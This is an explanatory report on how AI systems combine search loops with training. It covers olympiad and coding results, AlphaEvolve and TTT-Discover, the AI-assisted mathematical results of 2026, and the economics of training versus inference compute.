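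| Compute per problem, on Google's AI chips | Share solved |
|---|---|
| Tree search, 2 chip-minutes | 33.2% |
| Tree search, 12 chip-hours | 43.7% |
| With test-time training, 50 chip-days | 53.9% |
| With test-time training, 500 chip-days | 58.3% |

Each tenfold increase in compute added between four and five percentage points with either method. Hubert and colleagues value test-time training for problems that search alone doesn't solve. But the longest search in the table used a hundredth of the compute of the shortest test-time training, so the table can't show which method is better at equal compute.

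At the 2024 olympiad, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of them after two to three days of test-time training on each. A separate system solved the geometry problem, which brought the total to 28 points out of 42, one point short of gold.

A year later, Google DeepMind (2025) reported 35 points for a version of its Gemini Deep Think model that worked from the ordinary problem statements. OpenAI also scored 35. Its model worked without tools and within the contestants' time limits, according to a statement by OpenAI's Alexander Wei reproduced in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. So the formal language, the expert translators and the days of computation were no longer necessary for gold. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from trained reasoning, because both the models and the problems had changed. Deep Think also still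 used search, since it considered several solutions in parallel, according to heise online's *OpenAI and Google win gold at the Math Olympics*.

Most models of the time could not match this. In tests for *MathArena* (2025), the best of them scored slightly below 40% on the same problems. Huang and Yang then reached gold level by running publicly available models in a loop that checked and revised their proofs, so a loop could make up for some of the training that public models lacked.

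*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes Nvidia's entry to the 2026 olympiad, which scored 30 points from the official graders, one more than gold required. It ran three versions of the Ultra model in a loop: the general release, one with further distillation on proofs and one with further reinforcement learning. In the first round they wrote 384 proofs per problem. Two of the versions then each judged every proof eight times, and the loop accepted a proof only if all 16 judgements gave it full marks. Otherwise it sent the best proofs back with criticisms, for up to eight rounds. The run used about 2.3 billion tokens and 4,800 GPU hours.

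Moshkov and colleagues also ran each version alone on 30 other problems, worth 210 points in total. A jury of models from other companies marked the proofs.

| Version | Accepted proofs, round 1 | Accepted proofs, round 8 | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 34 | 145 | 162 |
| Further distillation | 70 | 147 | 165 |
| Further reinforcement learning | 47 | 152 | 180 |
| All three together | 91 | 167 | 188 |

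The final total also counts the best available proof for problems where the loop accepted none. Distillation doubled the first-round score, but that lead had almost disappeared after eight rounds. Reinforcement learning gave a more lasting advantage of 18 points. Here the loop substituted for much of the further training, whereas in Nvidia's programming experiments training increased the gains from the loop.

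The team's choice of problems explains some of the general release's late progress. A third were ones that this version had needed three to eight rounds to solve in an earlier run, so its score was likely to rise in those rounds. The first-round scores also depend partly on how strictly each version judged its own proofs.

By then, other models could match the loop's olympiad score with a much simpler set-up. Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, gave eight models the 2026 problems with one instruction and a tool for submitting the solution. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* reports a perfect 42 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 30 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose answers cost 12 cents in computing. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that a model from a Chinese social media company also got a perfect score.

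Cline's scores are somewhat generous. Cline kept each model's best result on each problem from several attempts, which is a search with the graders as verifier, and the 12 cents excludes the cost of the other attempts. The graders were also language models. Moshkov and colleagues found that their own verifier and their separate jury both gave Nvidia's entry about 32 points, two more than the official graders did, with the entire difference coming from problems 3 and 6. DeepSeek got five of its 30 points on those two problems, and one point fewer would have left it level with the gold threshold. Cline's graders did have reference solutions, which should have made them more reliable.

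On harder tests, loops still improve the scores of the strongest models. Aletheia, a Google system in which Deep Think generates, checks and revises proofs, scored 91.9 on the advanced part of a proof benchmark, according to Wizwand's *Mathematical Proof on IMO-ProofBench*. Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 76.7 and the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro scored 30. The comparison did not hold compute equal, so some of Aletheia's lead may come from using more compute on each problem.

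### One coding model in several harnesses

In software engineering, the model already controls much of the search. A current coding agent decides which file to open, when to run the tests and whether to try a different repair. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview was not trained to use tools to run code or edit files, so El-Kishky and colleagues ran it in a harness written by others. Later, o3, without any specialised search procedure, scored 22.8 points higher than o1 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems.

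People disagree about how much the harness still matters. Vaughan (2026) argues that improving it can help as much as moving to a better model. The argument draws on Claw-SWE-Bench, a June 2026 test with 350 software problems in eight programming languages. Nine models using the same harness scored between 48.6% and 78.0%, a range of 29.4 points, according to BestHub's *How Harness Design Alters Coding Agent Scores*. Changing only the harness moved scores by up to 27.4 points.

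In an extreme case from the same benchmark, GLM 5.1, a Chinese model, solved 19.1% of the problems when a minimal adapter connected the harness to the test and 73.4% with the full adapter. Differences this large probably depend more on whether the model could work with the files properly than on how clever the search was.

The differences between established harnesses are smaller. On SWE-bench Pro, Future AGI lists scores for Claude Opus 4.5 ranging from 45.89% in an independent test with a standard harness to 51.80% in Auggie, a commercial harness. The top three scores come from Auggie's developer, which had an interest in the result. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, the blogger msukhareva reports 83.1% for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex and 78.0% in another harness, Terminus 2.

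*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* is a more careful comparison. It covers two models in three open-source harnesses on the same 50 tasks. For each model, the harnesses' success rates were at most eight percentage points apart, and all but the largest gap could have been due to chance. With only 50 tasks, though, the experiment could easily miss a real difference of a few points. The number of tokens used per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40, so two harnesses with similar scores can have very different costs.

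### Training models for the loop

The loops of 2026 leave more to the model than o1-ioi's did, and making them more elaborate has often failed to improve results. Moshkov and colleagues tried showing the model several proofs at once, ranking proofs differently and deciding early which problems deserved more work. None of this improved the final score. Dropping weak candidates early sometimes discarded a proof that would have led to a correct one.

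Developers have also begun to train models for individual steps of a search loop, such as revising and judging. The distillation data for Nvidia's olympiad model contained about 415,000 examples. Only 14% were first attempts at a proof, while 16% showed how to revise a failed proof, 57% how to judge a proof, and the rest how to judge those judgements. The training data for GenCorrect's models also included examples of improving an earlier program. In both systems, ordinary source code still controls when to generate, check, revise and stop.

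Developers can train that coordination too, as in the "native parallel thinking" described earlier. Other models can divide work among copies of themselves. PulseAugur's *Claude Opus 4.6 solves 10 Putnam math competition problems autonomously* describes an experiment in which the model started 141 such copies, called subagents. Over 17.7 hours, it wrote proofs in a formal language for 10 of the 12 problems in a university mathematics contest. People had designed its tools, partly from the records of earlier experiments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists coordination of several agents among the capabilities tested. Neither case separates the benefit of training a model to coordinate from the benefit of a better model.

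If the model coordinates the work, its decisions to divide a task or abandon an approach no longer follow rules that people can read in advance. A harness can still log which subagents the model starts and what it tells them, but the reasons are recorded only in the model's chain of thought, if at all.

Even a well-trained coordinator would need separate runs for some purposes. In a five-hour contest, adding chips can't make one chain of thought much longer, but it allows more attempts at once. Nvidia could therefore use up to 760 graphics chips during the programming olympiad. An outer loop can also draw on other models, and it brings in information the model doesn't have, such as the contest's scores. In Nvidia's proof experiments, doubling the number of first-round attempts by the version with extra reinforcement learning raised the score from 135 to 139. Adding attempts by the distilled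 version instead, with about the same number of tokens, raised the score to 159.

On a particular set of problems, though, training can make the loop unnecessary. If a model already scores the full 42 points on the 2026 mathematical olympiad on its own, a loop can't raise its score, though it might make the result more reliable. Developers have since applied their loops to harder problems, including research-level mathematics. So far, better training has replaced many of the specialised procedures that people wrote for particular contests, but developers have returned to the basic cycle of generating, checking and revising wherever problems were still too hard for a single attempt.

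## Search loops in mathematical and scientific discovery

Some problems need solving only once. Once someone finds a faster way to multiply matrices, everyone else can copy it. It can therefore make sense to use an enormous amount of compute on a single answer. Training a special model for such a problem is harder to justify, because there will be no later questions to use it on. A general model is easier to justify because its other users help pay for it.

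### AlphaEvolve's loop

The best-known search loop for such problems is the one that Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind presented in *AlphaEvolve*. One of its test problems is to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. The user describes the problem in words, writes a simple starting program and supplies a scorer, which runs a program, rejects overlapping circles and adds up the radii. The loop then repeats four steps:

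1. It picks some of the better programs from a stored population and puts them in a prompt, along with their scores.
2. A language model suggests changes to them.
3. The scorer runs each changed program and gives it a number.
4. The loop adds the new programs and their scores to the population.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) applies AlphaEvolve to a large collection of mathematical problems. It compares the search to natural selection, with the model supplying the mutations and the scorer determining which programs are fit. DeepMind used two models for the mutations. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the faster one, Gemini Flash, supplies many varied ideas, and the stronger one, Gemini Pro, supplies deeper ones.

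Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, express one round of such a loop in symbols. In simplified form, it is

$$(s, c) \sim \text{reuse}(H),\qquad a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid d, s, c),\qquad H \leftarrow H\cup\{(s,a,s',r)\}$$

Here $H$ is the store of past attempts, $s$ the solution chosen as a starting point, $c$ other material from earlier attempts, and $d$ the problem description. The model $\pi_\theta$ writes a response $a$, which yields a new solution $s'$ with score $r$. The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the left, so the last step adds the attempt to the store. Engineers write the "reuse" rule, which favours high scores but sometimes picks a weaker solution so that the store doesn't fill up with near-copies of one program. The weights $\theta$ stay the same throughout, so any improvement between rounds comes from giving the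 model better material to work from.

In mathematics, the evolved programs are often search programs themselves. A program for arranging circles might start from a rough grid and then adjust thousands of positions with a numerical optimiser. The language model chooses the method, and ordinary code does the long calculation with far less compute than the model would need.

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The schoolbook method needs 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs 49. Applied repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix, AlphaEvolve's method takes about $N^{2.792}$ operations for $N\times N$ matrices, compared with $N^{2.807}$ for Strassen's. Mathematicians already had methods with lower exponents for enormous matrices, so the advance was in the count for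 this small size. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve tried 54 matrix sizes, matched the best known result for 38 and improved on it for 14.

The four steps leave out a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months adjusting their goals, constraints and scoring rules before the system gave valid solutions. They understood much of what they wanted only after a program had scored well by doing something else.

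*DeltaEvolve* (2026) tested which part of an AlphaEvolve-style loop improves the model's suggestions. One version put the best past programs in the prompt but hid their scores. Another showed the scores but picked the programs at random. Performance collapsed with random programs but not with hidden scores. The model evidently learns from seeing good code, and a score alone doesn't help it work out why a program is good. So selection matters a great deal, but the model still has to recognise what is worth copying.

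The details of the loop also make some difference. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source loop that did better than OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems with matched settings and budgets. On circle packing, a better loop has little left to gain. The second version of AlphaEvolve and two later systems with models of only 8 billion parameters all reached a total radius of 2.635983.

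### Training on the problem being solved

Yuksekgonul and colleagues added one line to the loop. After each batch of attempts, their system, TTT-Discover, also updates the weights:

$$\theta\leftarrow\text{train}(\theta,\ldots)$$

TTT-Discover trains a model on its own attempts at the one problem it is trying to solve. AlphaProof did something similar for formal proofs, but it practised on variants of the problem. TTT-Discover started from gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open model, and ran for 50 steps. At each step it chose eight earlier solutions and had the model make 64 attempts to improve each one, for a total of 25,600 attempts. The training changes only a small set of added weights, and a run costs about $500.

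Ordinary reinforcement learning would be a poor fit here because it raises the average score, whereas a discovery needs one excellent attempt and the rest can be terrible. TTT-Discover therefore gives an attempt $a$ with score $R(a)$ the weight

$$w(a)=\frac{e^{\beta R(a)}}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]}$$

With $\beta=50$, an attempt that scores 1.0 counts about 148 times as much as one that scores 0.9. If the weights were proportional to the scores, it would count only 1.1 times as much. A very large $\beta$ makes early training unstable, so the system adjusts $\beta$ during training. TTT-Discover chooses starting points with a rule like AlphaZero's, except that it rates a solution by the best result reached from it instead of the average.

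Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared this with two methods that leave the weights fixed. One made 25,600 independent attempts from scratch. The other made the same number of attempts using OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. All three methods used gpt-oss-120b.

| Problem | Best human | AlphaEvolve, second version | Independent attempts | OpenEvolve | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
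| Minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380965 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.50317 | 1.51004 | 1.50719 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9449 | 0.9591 |
| Program for A100 chips, microseconds | 4531.5 | | 9219.7 | | 2198.2 |
| Same task on H100 chips, microseconds | 1371.1 | | 5390.3 | | 1161.2 |

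Paul Erdős posed the minimum overlap problem in 1955. The task is to divide the numbers from 1 to $2n$ into two equal sets so that no difference between a member of one and a member of the other occurs too often. The autocorrelation inequalities limit how flat the convolution of a function with itself can be. The task in the last two rows is to write a fast program for a calculation used to predict protein structure.

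TTT-Discover, which trains the model on the problem itself, beat both fixed-weight methods in every available comparison. On the A100 chip, its program was more than four times as fast as the best of 25,600 independent attempts and about twice as fast as the best human entry. However, AlphaEvolve's bound on the second inequality is still better, and in another programming contest TTT-Discover did no better than the top human.

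The weight updates' share of the gain is less clear. TTT-Discover builds on its earlier solutions, unlike the independent attempts, so the gap between them includes the benefit of reuse. OpenEvolve also reuses solutions, so it is the closer comparison, but its prompts grew so long that many responses hit the length limit before finishing. All three methods had the same number of attempts, but TTT-Discover used extra compute to update its weights.

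Qwen3-8B, a smaller model trained in the same way, reached 1.50525 on the first inequality and 0.9472 on the second, better than OpenEvolve managed with gpt-oss-120b. On minimum overlap it reached 0.380932, worse than the larger model's independent attempts. Training on the problem therefore made up for a smaller network in two of the three cases, although gpt-oss-120b uses only a fraction of its weights for each token.

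The minimum overlap row also gives a reason to doubt that the loop explains AlphaEvolve's successes. AlphaEvolve used Google's Gemini 2.0 models. Taking the best of many independent attempts by a newer model, with no other loop, gave a better (lower) bound than AlphaEvolve's, which surprised Yuksekgonul and colleagues. On the first inequality, though, the same number of independent attempts did not even match the human record.

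Like any search, this one is limited by the quality of its scorer. The programming contest's organisers found that the winning code stores intermediate numbers at low precision. The rules allow this, but the organisers warned that it could cause numerical errors in full-scale use.

TTT-Discover combines search and training by updating the model's weights during the search. As with AlphaProof's test-time training, nearly all of a run counts as training compute, although it happens after the question arrives. The updates also make the log a less complete record of what the loop has learned. With fixed weights, everything the loop learns is in its store of programs and scores, which people can read. TTT-Discover keeps the same store, but some of what it learns is in the weights. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) describes a design that trains only a small model, which proposes high-level changes,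 while a much larger model with fixed weights writes the solutions. The design is meant to avoid the expense of training the larger model. It should also make the learned strategy easier to follow, provided the small model writes its proposals in plain words.

### The results of autumn 2026

AlphaEvolve and TTT-Discover both depend on scores that can rise gradually. A half-finished proof has no such score. Lean can confirm that each completed step is valid, but it can't rate how promising the approach is, so a person or another system has to decide which unfinished ideas deserve more work. In the large proofs of 2026, the model mostly made those decisions.

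In May 2026, one of OpenAI's models disproved a conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. OpenAI said the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model without scaffolding to search through proof strategies. The company had tried the model on a collection of Erdős's problems, so there was at least a search for a problem it could solve. Smithsonian Magazine reproduces a statement in which OpenAI instead credits a group of agents for its September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

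The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether $n$ true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each on three variables. Trying every setting takes about $2^n$ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c>0$. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than $n$.

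*A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with 14 million output tokens and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation, and there is a Lean version of the proof. By the standards of search loops, 14 million tokens is few. A TTT-Discover run produces about 410 million, based on the average length that Yuksekgonul and colleagues give, and Nvidia's entry to the 2026 mathematical olympiad used 2.3 billion.

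The token count makes a huge sampling operation unlikely, at least in the run that succeeded. But Anthropic doesn't say whether earlier runs failed, or whether the tokens came from one line of reasoning or several subagents. Claude could have used subagents, because it used a team of them for an earlier result that took only about twice as many tokens.

Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, attributes OpenAI's refutation to an internal AI system, which could be a single model or a large team. Lean verifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement means what it should. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, checked this and found the statement correct, though its bound is slightly weaker than the paper's. Szeider also worked out that the algorithm tries every possibility unless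 the input has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits, so it does not avoid exhaustive search on any input that a computer could process.

**The Riemann hypothesis.** The earlier result was a new lower bound connected with the zeta function, the subject of the Riemann hypothesis. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis itself. According to Anthropic, Claude tried 650 ideas, and all of them failed. Sumner told it to try again, and it coordinated about 60 subagents over a day and a half. They ran 2,400 commands, wrote hundreds of short programs and made thousands of numerical checks against known zeros of the function. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens.

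This was a fairly large search, but the model chose the candidates, divided the work and decided what to drop. Sumner contributed little except encouragement, but this kept the search going after 650 failures. In an outer loop, a stopping rule determines whether the search continues. Prompts can also keep a model working. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that most of the prompt behind one of OpenAI's proofs was there to get the model to put in enough effort.

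Anthropic reports that subagents checked the result by reviewing the arguments, looking for counterexamples, searching 54 papers for earlier versions of it and proving it again from scratch. Two of the company's mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, then examined it.

Alpöge's proof of the full hypothesis, released on 20 November, involved much more human direction. Alpöge had prepared for the problem since student days. Working with Claude from early October, Alpöge found two ideas that combined well in a simplified setting and steered the work towards a case where the same combination might succeed. Claude then supplied most of the technical argument, including steps in areas where Alpöge had little expertise, and its share of the work grew near the end. No count of the tokens, failed approaches or agents involved is public, and we can't tell how much search Claude did between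 exchanges.

More is known about the final check. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that Alpöge published only source code in Lean, with no paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematical library, certified the proof the next day after several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist, later confirmed both this proof and a 76,000-line version that appeared on 25 November. The first version was more than 200 times as long as it needed to be. It was too long for anyone to read, but the proof checker could still verify it.

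**Elliptic curves of high rank.** The search for these curves was enormous, though language models did very little of it directly. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form $y^2=x^3+ax+b$. Its rank is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all its solutions in fractions, apart from a finite number. Most curves have rank 0 or 1. Noam Elkies found one of rank at least 28 in 2006, and the record did not reach 29 until 2024.

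Elkies's method starts from a geometric surface that can be sliced into infinitely many curves, nearly all with a rank of at least 17. A fast test picks out curves likely to have a higher rank, and a slower program then searches those for extra points. Simons Collaboration's *Record breaking elliptic curve!* (2024) reports that this second stage found 12 more points for the 2024 record. *Elliptic curve rank growth in multi-quadratic extensions* (2026) reports that Alpöge and Ava Howell used Claude in August 2026 to find curves of rank at least 30 and then 31, and that Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li later reached 32.

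Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Li and others have searched about $10^{19}$ curves, by his estimate, and know of three among them with a rank of at least 32. A language model that used only 100 tokens on each curve would need $10^{21}$ tokens, about 70 trillion times as many as Claude used to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The search is feasible only because ordinary code tests each curve quickly.

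AI helped with the work around the search. Elkies had never published the equation of the surface, whose coefficients run to about 800 digits, and expected others to reconstruct it as a difficult exercise. Rubinstein was the first to do so, in August 2026, with Claude and xAI's Grok (Elkies, 2026, *An elliptic K3 surface X/Q(t) with Mordell-Weil rank 17, I*). Li has since found several other surfaces that work as well.

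How Claude found the first two curves is only partly known. Bischoff, in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*, reports that Alpöge and Howell, who both know the field well, gave an unreleased version of Claude a relatively simple prompt and had both records within days. Alpöge and Howell hadn't revealed their method when Elkies wrote on 25 August. Elkies checked that neither curve belongs to his own family of slices, so the curves came from another surface, another way of slicing the same one, or a different method. Quanta Magazine says that all the new curves come from Elkies's technique, which would rule out a different method. The number of curves Claude's code examined and the number of agents it used are also unknown.

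Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over $\mathbb{Q}$ of Large Rank* listed rank 30 as an open problem in the hope that an AI would need a useful new idea to solve it. The evidence so far suggests that no such idea was needed. Lewis Combes, who helped find one of the rank-32 curves, expected new records every week if anyone had a general method, but that hasn't happened.

Checking a curve takes very little work compared with finding it. The Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard's entry for the rank-31 record, *curve #302*, lists 31 points. Anyone can put their coordinates into the curve's equation, then calculate a determinant that would be zero if the points depended on one another. For this curve the determinant is about $5.5\times10^{39}$, so the points are independent.

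## When paying for training is cheaper than paying for search

A search for a record elliptic curve has to succeed only once, but an AI company's customers ask similar questions millions of times. A short calculation shows how many questions it takes for training to become cheaper than searching again for each one.

### The break-even number of uses

Suppose extra training costs $F$ and reduces the cost of each use from $c_0$ to $c_1$. After $n$ uses the savings come to $n(c_0-c_1)$, so the training has paid for itself once

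$$n > n^*=\frac{F}{c_0-c_1}$$

In an example with invented numbers, a system draws 100 samples per question at $0.05 each, or $5 per question, and $10 million of training would let it do equally well with one sample. The training then saves $4.95 per question and pays for itself after about 2 million questions. If inference prices fall fivefold and the cost of training stays the same, the saving shrinks to $0.99 per question, and the training pays for itself only after about 10 million questions.

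Cheaper chips also reduce the cost of training. If training and inference costs fall in proportion, the break-even number stays the same. It rises only when inference gets cheaper relative to training.

The saving also depends on how the developer trains the model. Forethought points out that, under the usual balance of network size and data, ten times the training compute makes each token about three times as expensive. The higher price hardly matters in the illustrative case, because one sample at 16 cents still replaces $5 of sampling, but it cancels the whole saving for a system that previously drew only three samples.

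**Latency.** If training shortens the wait by $t$ seconds and each second costs the user $w$, the saving per use becomes $c_0-c_1+wt$. A model that writes 30,000 tokens at 100 tokens a second takes five minutes to answer. Cutting that to 3,000 tokens saves four and a half minutes, or $4.50 for someone whose time is worth $60 an hour, which is probably far more than the tokens cost. Parallel samples take little longer than a single one, so latency is a good reason to use training to replace long chains of thought, but a weaker reason to replace repeated sampling. It hardly matters for jobs that run overnight.

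**Uncertain demand.** A developer has to pay for training before knowing how much the system will be used, but pays for search only as each question comes in. Suppose the system in the illustrative case is equally likely to get 6 million uses or 100,000. Training at once gains $19.7 million in the first case and loses $9.5 million in the second, for an average gain of about $5.1 million. A developer who relies on search for the first 100,000 uses, and trains only if demand continues, gains about $9.6 million on average.

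When the developer can't assign probabilities to future demand, the choice is what computer scientists call the ski-rental problem. The standard answer is to keep searching until the extra money spent on search equals the cost of training, and then to train. The developer then pays at most twice what it would have paid if it had known demand in advance.

A model that its developer replaces after six months needs about 11,000 uses a day to reach 2 million uses, and about 55,000 a day to reach 10 million. The weights then become obsolete, but the developer can use the practice problems, tests and recorded solutions to train the next model.

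### Smaller networks for busier models

The same reasoning helps decide how large a network to train. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added the compute used after release to the Chinchilla scaling law. They fix the quality that the developer wants and look for the network that reaches it with the least compute over its whole life,

$$6ND+2ND_{\text{inf}}$$

where $N$ and $D$ are the weights and training tokens, as before, and $D_{\text{inf}}$ is the number of tokens the model will handle in use. Moving along the curve of equal loss until this total stops falling gives the condition

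$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}}=\left(1+\frac{D_{\text{inf}}}{3D}\right)\frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

If nobody uses the model, this becomes Chinchilla's condition. Heavier use makes the term in brackets larger, which favours a smaller network trained on more data. The Train-to-Test laws described earlier extend the idea to models that answer each question many times.

A rough calculation shows how quickly the trade gets worse. Suppose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.35, which is close to published fits, and the original network was trained by Chinchilla's rule. A network half the size needs about 2.5 times the data to match it. Training the smaller network takes 25% more compute, but each token in use takes half as much, so the developer breaks even once the model has handled 1.5 times as many tokens as the original trained on. Halving the network again more than triples the training compute,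 and this second step breaks even only after 34 times as many tokens as the original trained on. If the original trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the two thresholds are about 2 trillion and 48 trillion.

Sardana and colleagues advise anyone who expects around a billion requests to train a smaller network for longer than Chinchilla's rule suggests. They trained 47 models to test their formula, and quality kept improving up to 10,000 training tokens per weight.

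Reasoning models push further in the same direction, because a longer chain of thought increases $D_{\text{inf}}$ even if the number of customers stays the same. There is probably a limit, since Epoch AI expects that a network below some size can't be a strong general agent, however its developer trains it. Models with equal loss may also perform differently on hard tasks.

### Equal spending, in theory and in the accounts

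Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* starts from the observation that generating a year's worth of OpenAI's tokens took about as much compute as training a leading model, although there is no obvious reason the two should be close. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Leading models at the time were trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating one.

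The proposed explanation is that developers can trade training compute for inference compute. Suppose a laboratory uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference, and that using ten times as much for training would let it use a tenth as much for inference at equal quality. The trade would reduce its total from 101 units to 20. The laboratory should keep shifting compute to training until doing so no longer reduces the total.

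More generally, let a tenfold cut in training require $10^a$ times as much inference. With $T$ for training compute and $I$ for inference compute, every split of the form

$$10^{-t}\,T+10^{at}\,I$$

gives the same performance. If $T$ and $I$ are already the cheapest split, this total has its minimum at $t=0$, so the derivative there is zero and $T=aI$. Training should then take a share of $a/(1+a)$.

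The exchange rates from earlier sections all put training's share of spending fairly close to half. Jones's rate of 15 for Hex implies 54%. The rates of between four and ten that follow from Ruiloba Portilla's token counts imply 38% to 50%. Ord's reading of the o1 charts gives a rate of about three for reinforcement learning, which implies a third. Even a rate of 100, the top of Villalobos and Atkinson's range, implies only two thirds. One kind of spending would be more than ten times the other only if the rate were below about 1.3 or above 10 billion.

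Company accounts now allow a rough test. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development (R&D), whereas R&D got more in 2024. The dollar totals for OpenAI come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and the amount for its 2024 R&D comes from Denain and Wu's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026). Epoch AI took the figures for Anthropic from press reports, and those for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, from documents the companies published before selling shares.

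| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | about $1.8 billion | 2.8 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | 1 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 1.5 |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 3.7 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 20 |

The two large companies are within a factor of three of equal spending. Z.ai is far from it, but its revenue was only $27 million against $312 million of expenses, so it was presumably building models for customers it didn't yet have.

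How well the theory fits the data depends on what counts as training, because R&D also includes experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models took only 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, 22.6% of MiniMax's and 12.3% of Z.ai's. OpenAI's final runs therefore cost about $480 million, and it spent nearly four times as much on inference. If that was the cheapest split, $a$ was about 0.27, so at the margin, training was a poor way to save on inference. Epoch AI had warned that developers might use up every known way of shifting work into training and still spend more on inference than on training.

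Counting only final training runs is too narrow, since experiments also improve the model that customers get. But comparing R&D with inference in the same year is misleading for a company growing as fast as OpenAI, because this year's R&D produces next year's models. OpenAI's spending on inference in 2025 is 1.6 times its $5 billion of R&D in 2024, whereas the same-year comparison puts inference at about a third of R&D. The accounts are consistent with Epoch AI's argument, but they give it little support because almost any figures would have been. They also don't test Sardana and colleagues' formula, which needs each model's size and training data, because the companies keep those secret for their best models.

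Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* gives newer data on supply, combining chip sales with an index of how well chips run AI models. The capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. These figures estimate what the world's chips could do and don't show how any laboratory divides its own. Together they imply that each unit of computing power delivered about 1.8 times as much inference as a year before. If training made no such gain, the break-even number would rise by the same factor each year. But reinforcement learning shares in the gain, since most of that work consists of running the model.

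Greater capacity has not made inference plentiful. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity was more than tripling each year, but its *AI scaling* summarises the same work as finding that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster. A shortage of chips makes training more expensive as well as search.

### How fast the price of a fixed capability falls

In February 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. Its main example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of them. In December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The number of tokens fell by a factor of 8.6, but each token cost nearly three times as much, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold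 a year.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest way to reach given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, for example, fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. Economists have instead built indices from list prices. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) adjusts the price per token for capability, speed and several other features, and *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) adjusts it for a capability scale estimated from benchmark scores.

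| Estimate | What it tracks | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | cheapest cost per question at a fixed score | 13-fold |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | cost of a given capability, roughly | 5- to 10-fold |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | list price per token, adjusted for quality | 3.4-fold |
| *The Price of Intelligence* | list price per token, adjusted for capability | 1.7-fold |

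Part of the gap comes from measuring price per token, which leaves out the saving when a newer model writes an eighth as many tokens. Another part comes from following the cheapest model at each score, which may be unusually good at that particular test. Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks overstate the ability of small distilled models, which tend to be more brittle in other work.

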